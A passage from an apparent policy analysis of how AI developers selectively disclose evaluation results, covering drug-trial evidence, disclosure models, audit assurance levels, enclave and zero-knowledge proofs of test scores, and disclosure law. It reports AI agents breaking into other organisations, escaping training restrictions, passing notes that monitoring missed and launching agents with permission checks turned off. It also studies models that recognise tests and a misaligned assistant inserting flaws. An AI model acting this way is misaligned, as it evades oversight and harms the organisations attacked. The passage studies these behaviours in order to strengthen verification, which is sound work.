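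Companies may also hide failures from their rivals, because a published failure can save a competitor from making the same mistake. *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022) finds that drug companies in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose trial results, and presents evidence that they were protecting their knowledge. An AI developer might have the same motive for not disclosing a failed safety method, even if the failure would not have alarmed the public.

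### Choosing the outcome after the trial

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied a form of selection that can occur even when every trial is published. They examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later.

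Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials before publication, but they had registered all 25 later ones, which meant declaring the main outcome in advance. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other outcome, so the success rate might have stayed close to its old level if the researchers had been free to present one of those as the main result.

Easier targets don't seem to be the main reason the earlier trials found benefits more often. Many of them did measure things like blood pressure or the narrowing of arteries, which a drug can often change more easily than it can prevent deaths. But by a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, among trials that measured deaths, strokes or other clinical events, 7 of the 14 early ones found a benefit, against 1 of the 21 later ones.

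Registration may not be the cause. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot establish causation. Still, the result makes it more worrying that AI developers can choose how to score a test after seeing how their model did.

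### How often managers stay silent

Economists cannot fully observe what company managers know, so they have to estimate how much managers withhold. In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic fitted a model of voluntary disclosure to managers' annual earnings forecasts. In the model, managers care about the share price and sometimes have no information to disclose. The estimates imply that managers face some obstacle to disclosure 35% of the time and withhold information 17% of the time when they have it.

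These two figures also imply that 24% of silent managers are withholding information, which is the share Bertomeu and colleagues report. Out of 100 cases, an obstacle keeps 35 managers silent, and 17% of the other 65, or about 11, choose silence, so about 11 of the 46 silent managers are withholding information.

In the earlier calculation with outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 100, an evidence probability of 65% implies that informed developers hide 37% of their results and that 41% of silent developers are hiding something. The estimates for managers are much lower. Earnings may not be spread evenly, and a manager who forecasts every year must consider how today's silence will affect the next forecast.

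The estimates also depend on the method and the data. Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic analysed quarterly forecasts and estimated strategic withholding at 4.3% to 20.7% when managers faced no obstacle. They rejected the hypothesis of strategic reporting for a third to two-thirds of firms. All of these figures depend on the model describing managers' behaviour correctly, so they are weaker evidence of withholding than the FDA's files. They do suggest that it would be a mistake to assume every silent AI developer is hiding something.

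### Does control over disclosure change the project?

Direct tests of the prediction about risk-taking are hard to find. *Strategic Disclosure of Risky Prospects* reports a market experiment in which sellers disclosed one of the two possible outcomes of a risky prospect. Buyers paid more, relative to the prospect's expected value, when they saw the higher outcome, but they lowered their bids when they knew the seller had chosen which one to show. The experiment did not test whether sellers would pick a riskier prospect.

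Drug development offers a closer comparison. A 2007 US law required companies to publish detailed results of both failed and successful trials. If the freedom to hide failures had encouraged risky projects, companies should have become more cautious once they lost it. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied company trials from 2002 to 2012 and found that, after the law, companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones.

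Hsu and colleagues attribute the change mainly to companies learning from each other's failures, although it is also consistent with the prediction. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend its project when its rivals suspended theirs, presumably because it then faced less competition. Afterwards, detailed news of rivals' failures made it more likely to stop. The effect was stronger when the news came from high-quality rivals and among companies short of money, which had more reason to avoid a likely failure.

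The study's main comparison also largely removes the effect that Ben-Porath and colleagues predict. The study compares diseases for which companies sponsored most of the trials with diseases for which universities and hospitals sponsored more. Journals had pushed academic researchers towards disclosure from 2004, so the 2007 law revealed more about the first group. But companies studying either group of diseases lost the power to hide their own failures, so comparing the groups cannot show the effect of that loss.

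Evidence on harm to patients is mixed. Hsu and colleagues found that firms working on the company-dominated diseases had fewer serious adverse events after the law. *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* found that affected firms had more recalls and more complaints to the FDA about adverse events and product problems. Complaints can increase because products are worse or because better-informed people report more problems. Both findings concern average harm, while the theory is about the spread of outcomes.

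*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues) finds that after a stricter FDA disclosure rule took effect in 2017, companies reported results within two years for 75% of unsuccessful mid-stage trials, up from 60%, and for 92% of successful ones, up from 85%. Development also slowed. The median mid-stage trial took about 900 days, up from 700, and fewer than half of early-stage trials led to another trial within a year, down from nearly 70%.

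Cunningham and colleagues think that companies were waiting to learn from their rivals. After the rule, but not before, companies were less likely to start a trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results. This is good evidence of waiting, but it does not show that companies moved to safer drugs. Cunningham and colleagues do mention that discouraging risk-taking is a possible drawback of disclosure.

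Companies might also run fewer trials because each trial is worth less to them when they cannot hide a failure. *Trials, Tricks and Transparency* makes this argument with a theoretical model. A company could respond this way without preferring a gamble to a safe project with the same average outcome.

### What a convincing test would need

To test whether selective disclosure affects risk-taking, a researcher would need to know which projects were available to a developer before anyone knew the results, and how widely each project's possible outcomes varied. Published results would be a misleading measure of risk because selective disclosure distorts them too. The researcher would also need to vary the developer's control over its own evidence without changing what the developer learns from rivals.

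A laboratory experiment could test whether selective disclosure encourages risk-taking by offering participants a choice between a sure 4 and a gamble on 0 or 6. In one group, participants would have a 50% chance of receiving proof of their outcome and could decide whether to show it to an investor. In the other, the investor would see the proof with the same probability, and participants could not withhold it. If participants are paid according to the investor's belief about their outcome, the theory predicts that the first group will gamble and the second will choose the sure 4. If the true rates of gambling were 60% and 40%, the experiment would need about 95 participants per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

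Varying the chance that participants have proof would help rule out a taste for gambling as the explanation. When participants also have a small stake in the true outcome, the theory predicts that they will choose the sure 4 if they never or always have proof, and the gamble if they sometimes have it. People who just enjoy gambling would have no reason to follow that pattern.

Guttman and Meng (2021), in *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency*, derive predictions that researchers could test on companies. In their model, a manager secretly chooses between a safer and a riskier project and may then learn how productive it is. The manager decides whether to tell the market, then chooses how much more to invest. Uninformed managers lose more on the riskier project because they cannot match their investment to its productivity. Even so, managers are more likely to choose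 the riskier project when they care more about the short-term share price or are more likely to learn its productivity.

This model is a little closer to AI development than the basic one because the manager can still act on what they learn, just as an AI developer might expand a promising system or scale back a disappointing one. If the theory carries over, developers can be expected to take more hidden risks shortly before raising money. But an upcoming funding round might encourage risk-taking for other reasons, such as a need to catch up with a rival, so researchers testing the theory would also have to compare developers that differed in how much they could hide.

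The drug laws might still allow a better test. A company with no close rivals working on the same disease would learn little from other companies' disclosures, so a shift towards safer projects after the law would more likely reflect its own loss of secrecy. Researchers could estimate the risk of each new project from the past record of similar drugs.

### Bad news about AI systems in 2026

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files, so the available evidence consists of bad news that somebody chose to reveal. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) recounts several incidents in which AI models escaped tests or broke into other companies' systems. The table gives the timing of three of them, based on the companies' statements and press reports.

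| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, according to OpenAI | July 16 for the attack; July 21 for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's Claude models break into three organisations during tests | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agent escapes its restrictions during training | September 20 | By September 25 | By September 25 | OpenAI |

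In the Hugging Face case, the public heard about the attack four days before OpenAI, by its own account, found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then took about a day to acknowledge its role. Anthropic's delay could have lasted from a few days to more than three months, depending on when it discovered the breaches. To judge whether a developer withheld bad news, outsiders need to know when it learned of the problem, and they usually have to take the developer's word for that date.

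Even an accurately reported discovery date can be misleading. According to Gioino, OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the attack, and the company's monitoring failed to flag this. OpenAI may therefore have held relevant records long before anyone there understood them. A developer that reads its logs less carefully will discover problems later, and can then appear quicker to disclose them.

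OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic said its models had been running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that evaluations published before release may not have represented how companies used their models. He also suggested that missing safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents, though he did not name one.

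### Why a developer might publish bad news

In the simple model, a developer never publishes a result worse than the silence belief, but it may publish a bad result if outsiders expect something worse. Suppose that after the Hugging Face breach, outsiders expected an outcome of 3 from any large developer that had said nothing about its own tests. A developer with an embarrassing 4 would then gain by publishing it. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the breach, so a fall in the silence belief could have contributed to the disclosure, but the timing alone does not establish that.

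Managers may also disclose a breach because they expect it to be discovered, since its victims may have evidence of it. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022) show that leaks discourage disclosure when they are rare but encourage it when they are sufficiently likely. A leak hurts managers who hide information, but when nothing leaks, staying silent benefits them more because outsiders take the absence of a leak as a good sign.

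A simplified version shows how strong the threat has to be. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the developer cares only about beliefs and has evidence 75% of the time. If it is caught hiding a result, it loses 5 points on top of the damage from the result itself.

| Chance that a hidden result leaks | Developer hides everything below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33 |
| 50% | 34 |
| 80% | 25 |
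| 90% | 4 |

Without the 5-point penalty, leaks would never encourage disclosure in this example. If half of hidden results leaked, the developer would hide everything below 39, compared with 33 if none leaked. If being caught is no worse than disclosing, the developer loses nothing by hiding a bad result that might not leak.

The idea that developers disclose what they expect others to discover fits OpenAI's acknowledgement in July well, because Hugging Face had already reported the attack. It may also explain Anthropic's disclosure, since three other organisations might have found traces of the breaches. It poorly explains some of the admissions in the Mythos 5.1 system card, because outsiders had almost no chance of discovering that the model had, very rarely, launched other agents inside Anthropic with permission checks turned off.

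The law can penalize concealment. Marinovic and Varas (2016) cite Toyota, which paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation into its handling of unintended acceleration in its cars. They also describe the drug Avandia, whose maker had concealed two internal studies. Avandia's sales and the company's share price fell sharply after outside researchers published their own study. A developer whose model has broken into another company's systems might reasonably fear that concealment would worsen its legal position. But fear of lawsuits can also keep a developer silent, as with jailbreak reports.

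A developer might instead publish bad news to build a reputation for candour, but this may not benefit it. In the example above, without leaks, outsiders expect 33 from a silent developer. If they trusted it to publish everything, they would expect 50 when it is silent. It has no evidence a quarter of the time, so it would gain about 4 points on average from this trust. But it also has a result below 33 a quarter of the time, and it would lose the same 4 points on average by publishing those results.

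Candour can still benefit a developer if it convinces outsiders that the developer is not gambling. A developer known to publish everything has no reason to choose a gamble on 0 or 6 over a sure 4, so outsiders can safely expect 4. A developer that hides bad results can end up with an average of only 3. The advantage of candour depends on outsiders noticing when a developer stops being candid. It also shrinks or disappears if many outsiders trust silent developers anyway, as the experiments on silence suggest they do.

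Finally, people at the company may sincerely want to reduce the danger. As explained earlier, caring about the true outcome does not by itself change what a developer publishes. The developer must also think that publishing will do some good, for instance by warning others about a flaw. If this benefit is worth *d*, the developer publishes any result above

*x̂* − *d*/(1 − α).

Suppose the silence belief, *x̂*, is 40 and the benefit is worth 5 points. A developer with α = 0 publishes everything above 35, one with α = 0.5 publishes everything above 30, and one with α = 0.9 publishes everything. A developer with a higher α now publishes more because it cares more about the outcome and less about the damage to its image.

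OpenAI's September disclosure is somewhat better evidence of concern than words alone would be, because the company also paused training for the second time in three months. A pause delays development, though OpenAI could also have paused to respond to political pressure or repair its reputation. The admissions in the Mythos 5.1 card could reflect either concern or an interest in reputation, but Anthropic risked little by making them because it had found so little of this behaviour.

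None of this shows how much bad news developers withhold. An incident that a company concealed cannot appear in the table, just as the 22 missing antidepressant trials did not appear in the journals. A developer that has made several candid disclosures may be publishing nearly everything or very little.

The disclosure dates are also not direct evidence of project choice, because a developer can gamble and promptly admit that it went wrong, or choose a safe project and report on it late. The companies' decisions to run tests without their usual safeguards are more relevant, but such tests can have a good purpose, because safeguards may hide what a model is able to do. Linking those decisions to control over disclosure would require knowing whether the companies would have run the same tests if outsiders had been certain to see the results.

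## Audits and technical proof of evaluation results

Researchers could tell which antidepressant trials were missing from the journals because the FDA held the complete files. Publishing the complete file on an AI model would give away trade secrets and perhaps help someone build a weapon. A developer can instead show its evidence in confidence to an auditor, who tells the public which claims the evidence supports. It can also use special hardware or mathematics to prove that a model got a certain score without revealing the model. Much of this work goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Brundage and other researchers on how developers could make verifiable claims.

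### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards |
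| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's internals, samples of test logs, records of decisions and computing use; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant internal communications, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
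| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records and the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

Brundage and colleagues guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. When they wrote, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. METR's later arrangement inside Anthropic, with access close to that of the company's own risk teams, looks more like AAL-2.

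An AAL-1 auditor may confirm a published score without learning whether the developer left out worse ones. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the developer's internal tests and reads some of its logs, so it can catch selective reporting in the areas it samples. But an honest evaluator must see everything the developer sees to fully remove the developer's incentive to take hidden risks, and AAL-3 is the first level that comes close to that access.

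Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. The auditor would have to establish that nothing important is missing. This is hard because a small act, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences. Auditors could compare the total work done by a company's chips with the training runs it has disclosed to limit how large a hidden run could be, but this accounting is hard to do well.

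Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a sceptical auditor is often what the company most needs to protect. Findings also go out of date, sometimes within days, when a developer changes a filter or the instructions it gives a model, so the top levels would require constant monitoring for such changes. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

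Under one proposal, when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. This resembles the scepticism in the unraveling argument, but the auditor is much better placed to apply it than an ordinary reader, because the auditor knows what access it requested.

### Who pays and who chooses

AI evaluators currently get their funding from philanthropy and the companies they assess. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings helps, but the auditor may still hope that a favourable report will bring more work or continued access. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors competing for clients sometimes just approved what the clients had done.

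A developer that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. It could also gain by approaching several equally strict auditors, because their judgements will sometimes differ. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system, independently of the others. A developer that secretly consults three and publishes only the best report has a 49% chance of getting a pass, and consulting five raises the chance to 67%. Publicly announcing every audit when it begins would make this much harder, since readers would notice the missing reports.

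In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few clients. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit might be necessary, or that auditors could also work for smaller AI companies.

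Insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead of the audited company. Insurers have a strong interest in measuring risk accurately, but mainly for losses they expect to cover, which may exclude the worst disasters. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence about which works best, though they would require someone other than the audited company to pay at AAL-3.

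Close contact with a company's staff may improve an auditor's evidence, but it can also threaten the auditor's independence, as money can. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warns that auditors who work beside a company's staff and join them for drinks will find it harder to criticise them.

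### Running a test inside protected hardware

Technical proof could reduce how much anyone has to trust the auditor. It could also solve a practical problem: the evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret from the developer, and the developer wants to keep its model secret from the evaluator. If the evaluator sends its questions through an API, the developer receives them and might train later models on them. If the developer hands over the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, the evaluator could leak them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports no known case of a developer giving an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to keep test questions secret.

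A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to see or alter what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how to run a safety test in one:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test questions and the code that scores the answers.
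2. The enclave starts up with publicly available software. Its chip signs a statement identifying that software and a new encryption key, using a secret signing key that nobody can extract.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score.
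5. The chip signs a certificate linking the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the code. The enclave publishes the certificate in a public log.

A hash is a short string computed from a file. In practice, nobody can find a different file with the same hash, so a hash can identify a model without revealing its weights. A certificate from the chip that runs the test lists the hashes of the model and the test, along with the score. It proves that the model got that score on that test, provided that the chip is secure and its maker is honest. Researchers have found several ways to attack such chips. A developer could repeat the test on chips from different makers, so that a forger would have to defeat all of them, but a flaw in any one could then leak the model.

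Schnabl and colleagues tried their method on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They used Amazon's protected processors, which lack the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it costs on an ordinary GPU. At the speeds they measured, the work would take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. They expect protected GPUs to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal cost.

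Fitting the model into the enclave required a smaller version with less precise weights. This version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the more precise version on the GPU scored 58.9%. Part of the gap arose because the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. The enclave can certify that the smaller version came from the full model, but not that the two are equally capable. If the full model is close to a danger threshold, testing the smaller one could give false reassurance.

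Protected GPUs can already run models of this size without such heavy compression. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports running models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a single protected GPU, though not for safety tests. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part in a trial of mutually confidential evaluation, but only with small models that were not in public use.

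### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The technique removes the need to trust a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof to show that models with secret weights had achieved stated scores on public data. In outline, it works like this:

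1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to that model.
2. Someone chooses the test questions, ideally after the developer has made its commitment so that it cannot adjust the model to suit them.
3. The developer runs the model and computes a proof that the answers follow from the committed weights.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and then check that the answers earn the stated score.

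The questions can be secret too. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes versions that hide the inputs, the weights or both, and publish hashes of whatever is hidden. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof into one part for each layer of the model, so that many computers can work on it at once. The person checking the proof also compares the hash of the weights with the one the developer has announced for the model.

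These proofs take much longer to produce than to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. At that rate, producing proofs for a 500-question test would take about 54 hours on the same equipment, even with only one proof per question. Tests in which a model works on a task for hours would need many more proofs. The paper's own method takes a fraction of a second, but its proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and discloses some of the model's weights.

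Zero-knowledge proofs have not yet been fully demonstrated on larger models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long proofs would take for models with up to 13 billion parameters and sequences of 512 tokens, by timing the separate operations on artificial data and adding up the times. Brundage and colleagues think zero-knowledge proofs need more research before they are efficient enough for practical use at scale. Developers rarely publish the size of their frontier models, but these probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, so protected hardware seems the more realistic option for now.

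### What a valid proof leaves open

Each of these methods proves something narrower than "this system is safe".

| Method | What it establishes | What readers must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | A model with this hash got this score on a test with that hash | The chip's security and its maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with this hash gave these answers to these questions | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |
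| Registered log of runs | These runs took place, under rules fixed beforehand | That nobody ran the test outside the log |

A technical proof can certify a test's result even if the test is bad. If a developer asks a model ten easy biology questions and the model gets them wrong, the hardware will sign the result, but that is weak evidence about whether the model could help a skilled attacker. Someone still has to judge whether the test measures the danger, and that is a large part of an auditor's job.

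A score also does not prove that customers are using the tested model. Schnabl and colleagues address this by running the public product in an enclave too, which attaches a certificate to each answer showing that it came from the audited model. Microsoft already sells a service that runs a model in protected hardware and lets customers verify which model, software and standing instructions are in use, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Where a product runs on ordinary hardware, AAL-2 auditors would compare statistical patterns in its answers with those of the tested model. This comparison may reveal a change of weights, but researchers know little about whether it can reliably detect changes to instructions or filters.

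Even perfect matching would cover only one product, and a developer may have many versions of a model, including internal ones with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a sound finding about a company's best-behaved system as a finding about the whole company.

### Registering tests and logging every run

A developer that can prove every score may still publish only the best ones. To prevent this, it could register each test before running it, by publishing hashes of the model, questions and scoring code and the planned number of runs, and then record every run in a log that nobody can alter. Readers could see whether 20 planned runs had produced 20 results, and the developer could not choose its scoring rule after seeing how the model did. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors set their questions, measures and criteria for success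 in advance.

Registering a test lowers the result that outsiders expect when a developer stays silent. In the earlier model, where outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the developer has evidence half the time, outsiders expect 41 if it publishes nothing. If the developer has registered the test and everyone knows that only one registered run in 20 fails for innocent technical reasons, they expect 18. The developer would then gain by publishing a 30 that it would previously have hidden.

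The log in *Attestable Audits* would only partly expose withheld results. The enclave publishes one certificate when it starts up and another with the final score. Schnabl and colleagues do not try to protect against blocked communications, so a developer that controlled the network could stop a bad score from reaching the log. Readers would then see a test that began and never finished, but they might not know whose result was missing, because the first certificate does not identify the model. Registering the model's hash before the test would fix this.

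A developer might also practise without logging its tests. If the questions are public, it can run the test privately and repeatedly, then register only when it expects a good score. If only the enclave can decrypt the questions, the developer cannot rehearse that exact test, though it can write a similar one. Showing that a developer ran no other tests would require something close to AAL-4. Records of computing use would be less helpful for detecting hidden tests than hidden training, because a short test uses far less computing power than a large training run. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying employees who report hidden activity.

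Developers could avoid registration requirements by not registering tests they expect to go badly, so registration works best when someone else decides which tests a developer must run.

### Secret questions and recognisable tests

Publishing a test's questions lets everyone judge its quality, but developers may then train models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores overstate what the models can do or how safely they behave. In *Double Blind Evals*, the evaluator prepares secret questions using a mock version of the model's interface, and the questions are given to the model only inside an enclave. But the public then has to trust the evaluator's judgement about the questions. An evaluator could publish them after retiring the test, and their hash would confirm that they were the ones used. Even that might be unsafe for tests about biological weapons, because the questions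 and correct answers can themselves be hazardous.

A model may be able to recognise that it is being tested even if the questions are secret. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) study how much this matters in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, using a hypothetical coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If it is misaligned, its goal is to insert security flaws into its code. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no flaws, uses the assistant 10,000 times. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

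| A misaligned assistant ... | Chance that it passes | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned | Average flaws if the company uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| inserts flaws 1% of the time, whatever the situation | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| cannot tell tests from real use, and inserts flaws at the rate that serves it best | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| can always tell tests from real use | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

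In the second case, running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would leave the chance of passing at 37% but reduce the average number of flaws from 10 to 1. In the last case, more tests would not help. More tests can also be useless if the assistant only sometimes recognises real use, because it may behave well until it is sure that the use is real. A certificate proving that the assistant had passed would be equally valid in every case.

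Current models probably fall between these extremes. Krywko describes experiments by Transluce that gave models the same tasks but different information about who was asking. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took to be employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did. Chiodo therefore wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples would not help people anticipate new problems.

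Kovařík and colleagues note that even when a model recognises that it is being tested, the test can show that it has some ability. A model may hide what it can do, but it cannot solve a problem that is beyond it unless it cheats. Developers usually want to prove that a model lacks dangerous abilities, but technical proof is therefore better at establishing that a model has them.

### When more precise evidence makes decisions worse

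Even if a test measures danger, a more precise result does not always improve decisions. *The Wrong Kind of Information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2022) studies people who decide whether to undertake a risky project using two pieces of information, only one of which a court can later verify. Doctors, for example, have test results on file but also rely on their own examination of the patient. The court always sees the verifiable information, unlike in Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, where partial verifiability can be worse than none because the developer hides bad results.

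In AI, the verifiable information might be a certified test score, and the unverifiable part might be the judgement of the developer's engineers. Careful developers want to go ahead only with projects likely to succeed, while reckless ones want to go ahead with every project. If a project fails after a bad score, the court may punish the developer, but it cannot tell whether the engineers had good reasons to expect success.

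Suppose that 70% of projects would succeed, 80% of developers are careful and the rest are reckless, and the score and the engineers are each right 75% of the time, independently. Society gains 1 from a success and loses 1 from a failure, so a project is worth pursuing if either the score or the engineers' view is favourable. In a version of the model where the court commits to a penalty in advance, a penalty of 1.3 for failing after a bad score leads all developers to go ahead exactly when they should. It exceeds the roughly 1.26 needed to stop reckless developers when the score and the engineers' view are both bad. It is also below 1.33, the most that careful developers will risk to follow their engineers' advice over a bad score. On average, 100 potential projects then produce 52.5 more successes than failures.

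If the score becomes right 80% of the time, a failure after a bad score is more likely. Careful developers dislike the failure itself as well as the penalty, so any penalty above 0.75 now stops them from going ahead after a bad score. Stopping reckless developers still takes a penalty of about 1.19. The court can drop the penalty, which gives 51.6 more successes than failures, or keep it high enough to stop reckless developers, which also stops careful ones and gives 50.9. Both results are worse than the 52.5 possible with the less accurate test.

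The loss is small and disappears once the score is right more than about 82% of the time. Kuvalekar and colleagues stress that a large enough improvement in verifiable information always helps, and they find that better *unverifiable* information never makes matters worse. The example assumes that one favourable sign is enough to justify going ahead. That assumption suits an ordinary product better than a system that might cause a catastrophe, where too much caution is less harmful than too little.

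A careful developer might shelve a valuable safety method because it did badly on a certified test, even though the developer's engineers had good reason to distrust the test. Auditors could reduce this problem by interviewing the engineers and keeping dated records of their reasons before the developer decides whether to use the method. If the project later failed, a court could then consider those records as well as the score.

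## Disclosure duties, liability and approval

Certified test results do little for outsiders if the developer may withhold the bad ones. Lawmakers can require the developer to disclose bad results, make it pay for the harm its systems cause, or forbid it to release a system without permission. Each rule changes a different part of the economic model.

### A duty to disclose every finding

Suppose a law makes the developer show whatever evidence it has. Outsiders then see the outcome with probability *q1* whether it is good or bad, and the developer's expected payoff from a project is

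αE(*x*) + (1 − α)[*q1*E(*x*) + (1 − *q1*)*x̂*].

The project affects this payoff only through its average outcome, E(*x*). The payoff no longer includes the average shortfall below the silence belief, the term that made risky projects attractive. Ben-Porath and colleagues therefore find that mandatory disclosure leads the developer to choose the first-best project, unless α and *q1* are both zero.

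The duty also helps when some projects are easier to prove than others. In an earlier example, outsiders' expectations kept a developer with α = 0.25 in a project that yielded 0 or 2.4, although it could have chosen a sure 4 that it could never prove. Suppose it can prove the worse project's result 99% of the time. Without a duty, outsiders who see no evidence infer that the developer is almost certainly hiding a 0, so secretly switching to the sure 4 would lower its payoff from 1.2 to about 1.02. Under the duty, the developer is silent only when it has no evidence, so outsiders who see none still expect 1.2, and switching raises its payoff to 1.9.

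### Tests that nobody runs

A duty to disclose covers only what the developer has found. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) that such a duty can therefore discourage firms from learning about their products. Firms have more to gain from testing if they can publish good results and hide bad ones. Mandatory disclosure is better for consumers given what firms already know, but voluntary disclosure can be better overall if it leads firms to learn much more.

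Suppose outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a developer cares only about what outsiders believe its outcome to be. It can learn the outcome from a private test that lowers its payoff by 5 points. Outsiders who think it has not tested expect 50. Under a duty to disclose, the test results would also average 50, so testing would not raise the average belief and the developer does not test. Without the duty, it could publish results above 50 and hide the others, which would raise the average belief to 62.5, so it tests. Once outsiders realise this, the unraveling argument applies and the developer publishes everything. In this example, the duty to disclose therefore prevents outsiders from learning the outcome.

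Ben-Porath and colleagues' model does not capture the harm from this loss of information, because evidence in the model only changes beliefs. In practice, a developer can also act on a bad result, so a law that discouraged testing could do real damage.

One reply is to require testing as well as disclosure. This works best when a regulator can specify the test and check that the firm ran it properly, as with crash tests for cars. But AI tests go out of date quickly, and a developer that fears a bad result can run a required test without trying hard to bring out a dangerous ability. Requiring both is still better than requiring disclosure alone, particularly if someone other than the developer chooses the tests.

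Polinsky and Shavell also find that the two disclosure rules are equivalent under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. The equivalence depends on the firm being able to pay. Consumers who expect full compensation need not worry about the risk, so the firm gains nothing by hiding it.

### Scrutiny and novel projects

Disclosure can also make people too cautious if others will judge their decisions in hindsight. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, study someone who draws up a list of options, learns something privately and then picks one. Later, an evaluator compares the result with the best result that any option on the list would have given. The person may have had good reasons for rejecting the option that turned out best but be unable to prove them. The model penalizes the person by *K* times the gap between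 the two results, where *K* is the intensity of the scrutiny.

Their example is a physician whose patients are equally likely to be of two types. The table shows how well each treatment works.

| Treatment | Type 1 patient | Type 2 patient |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

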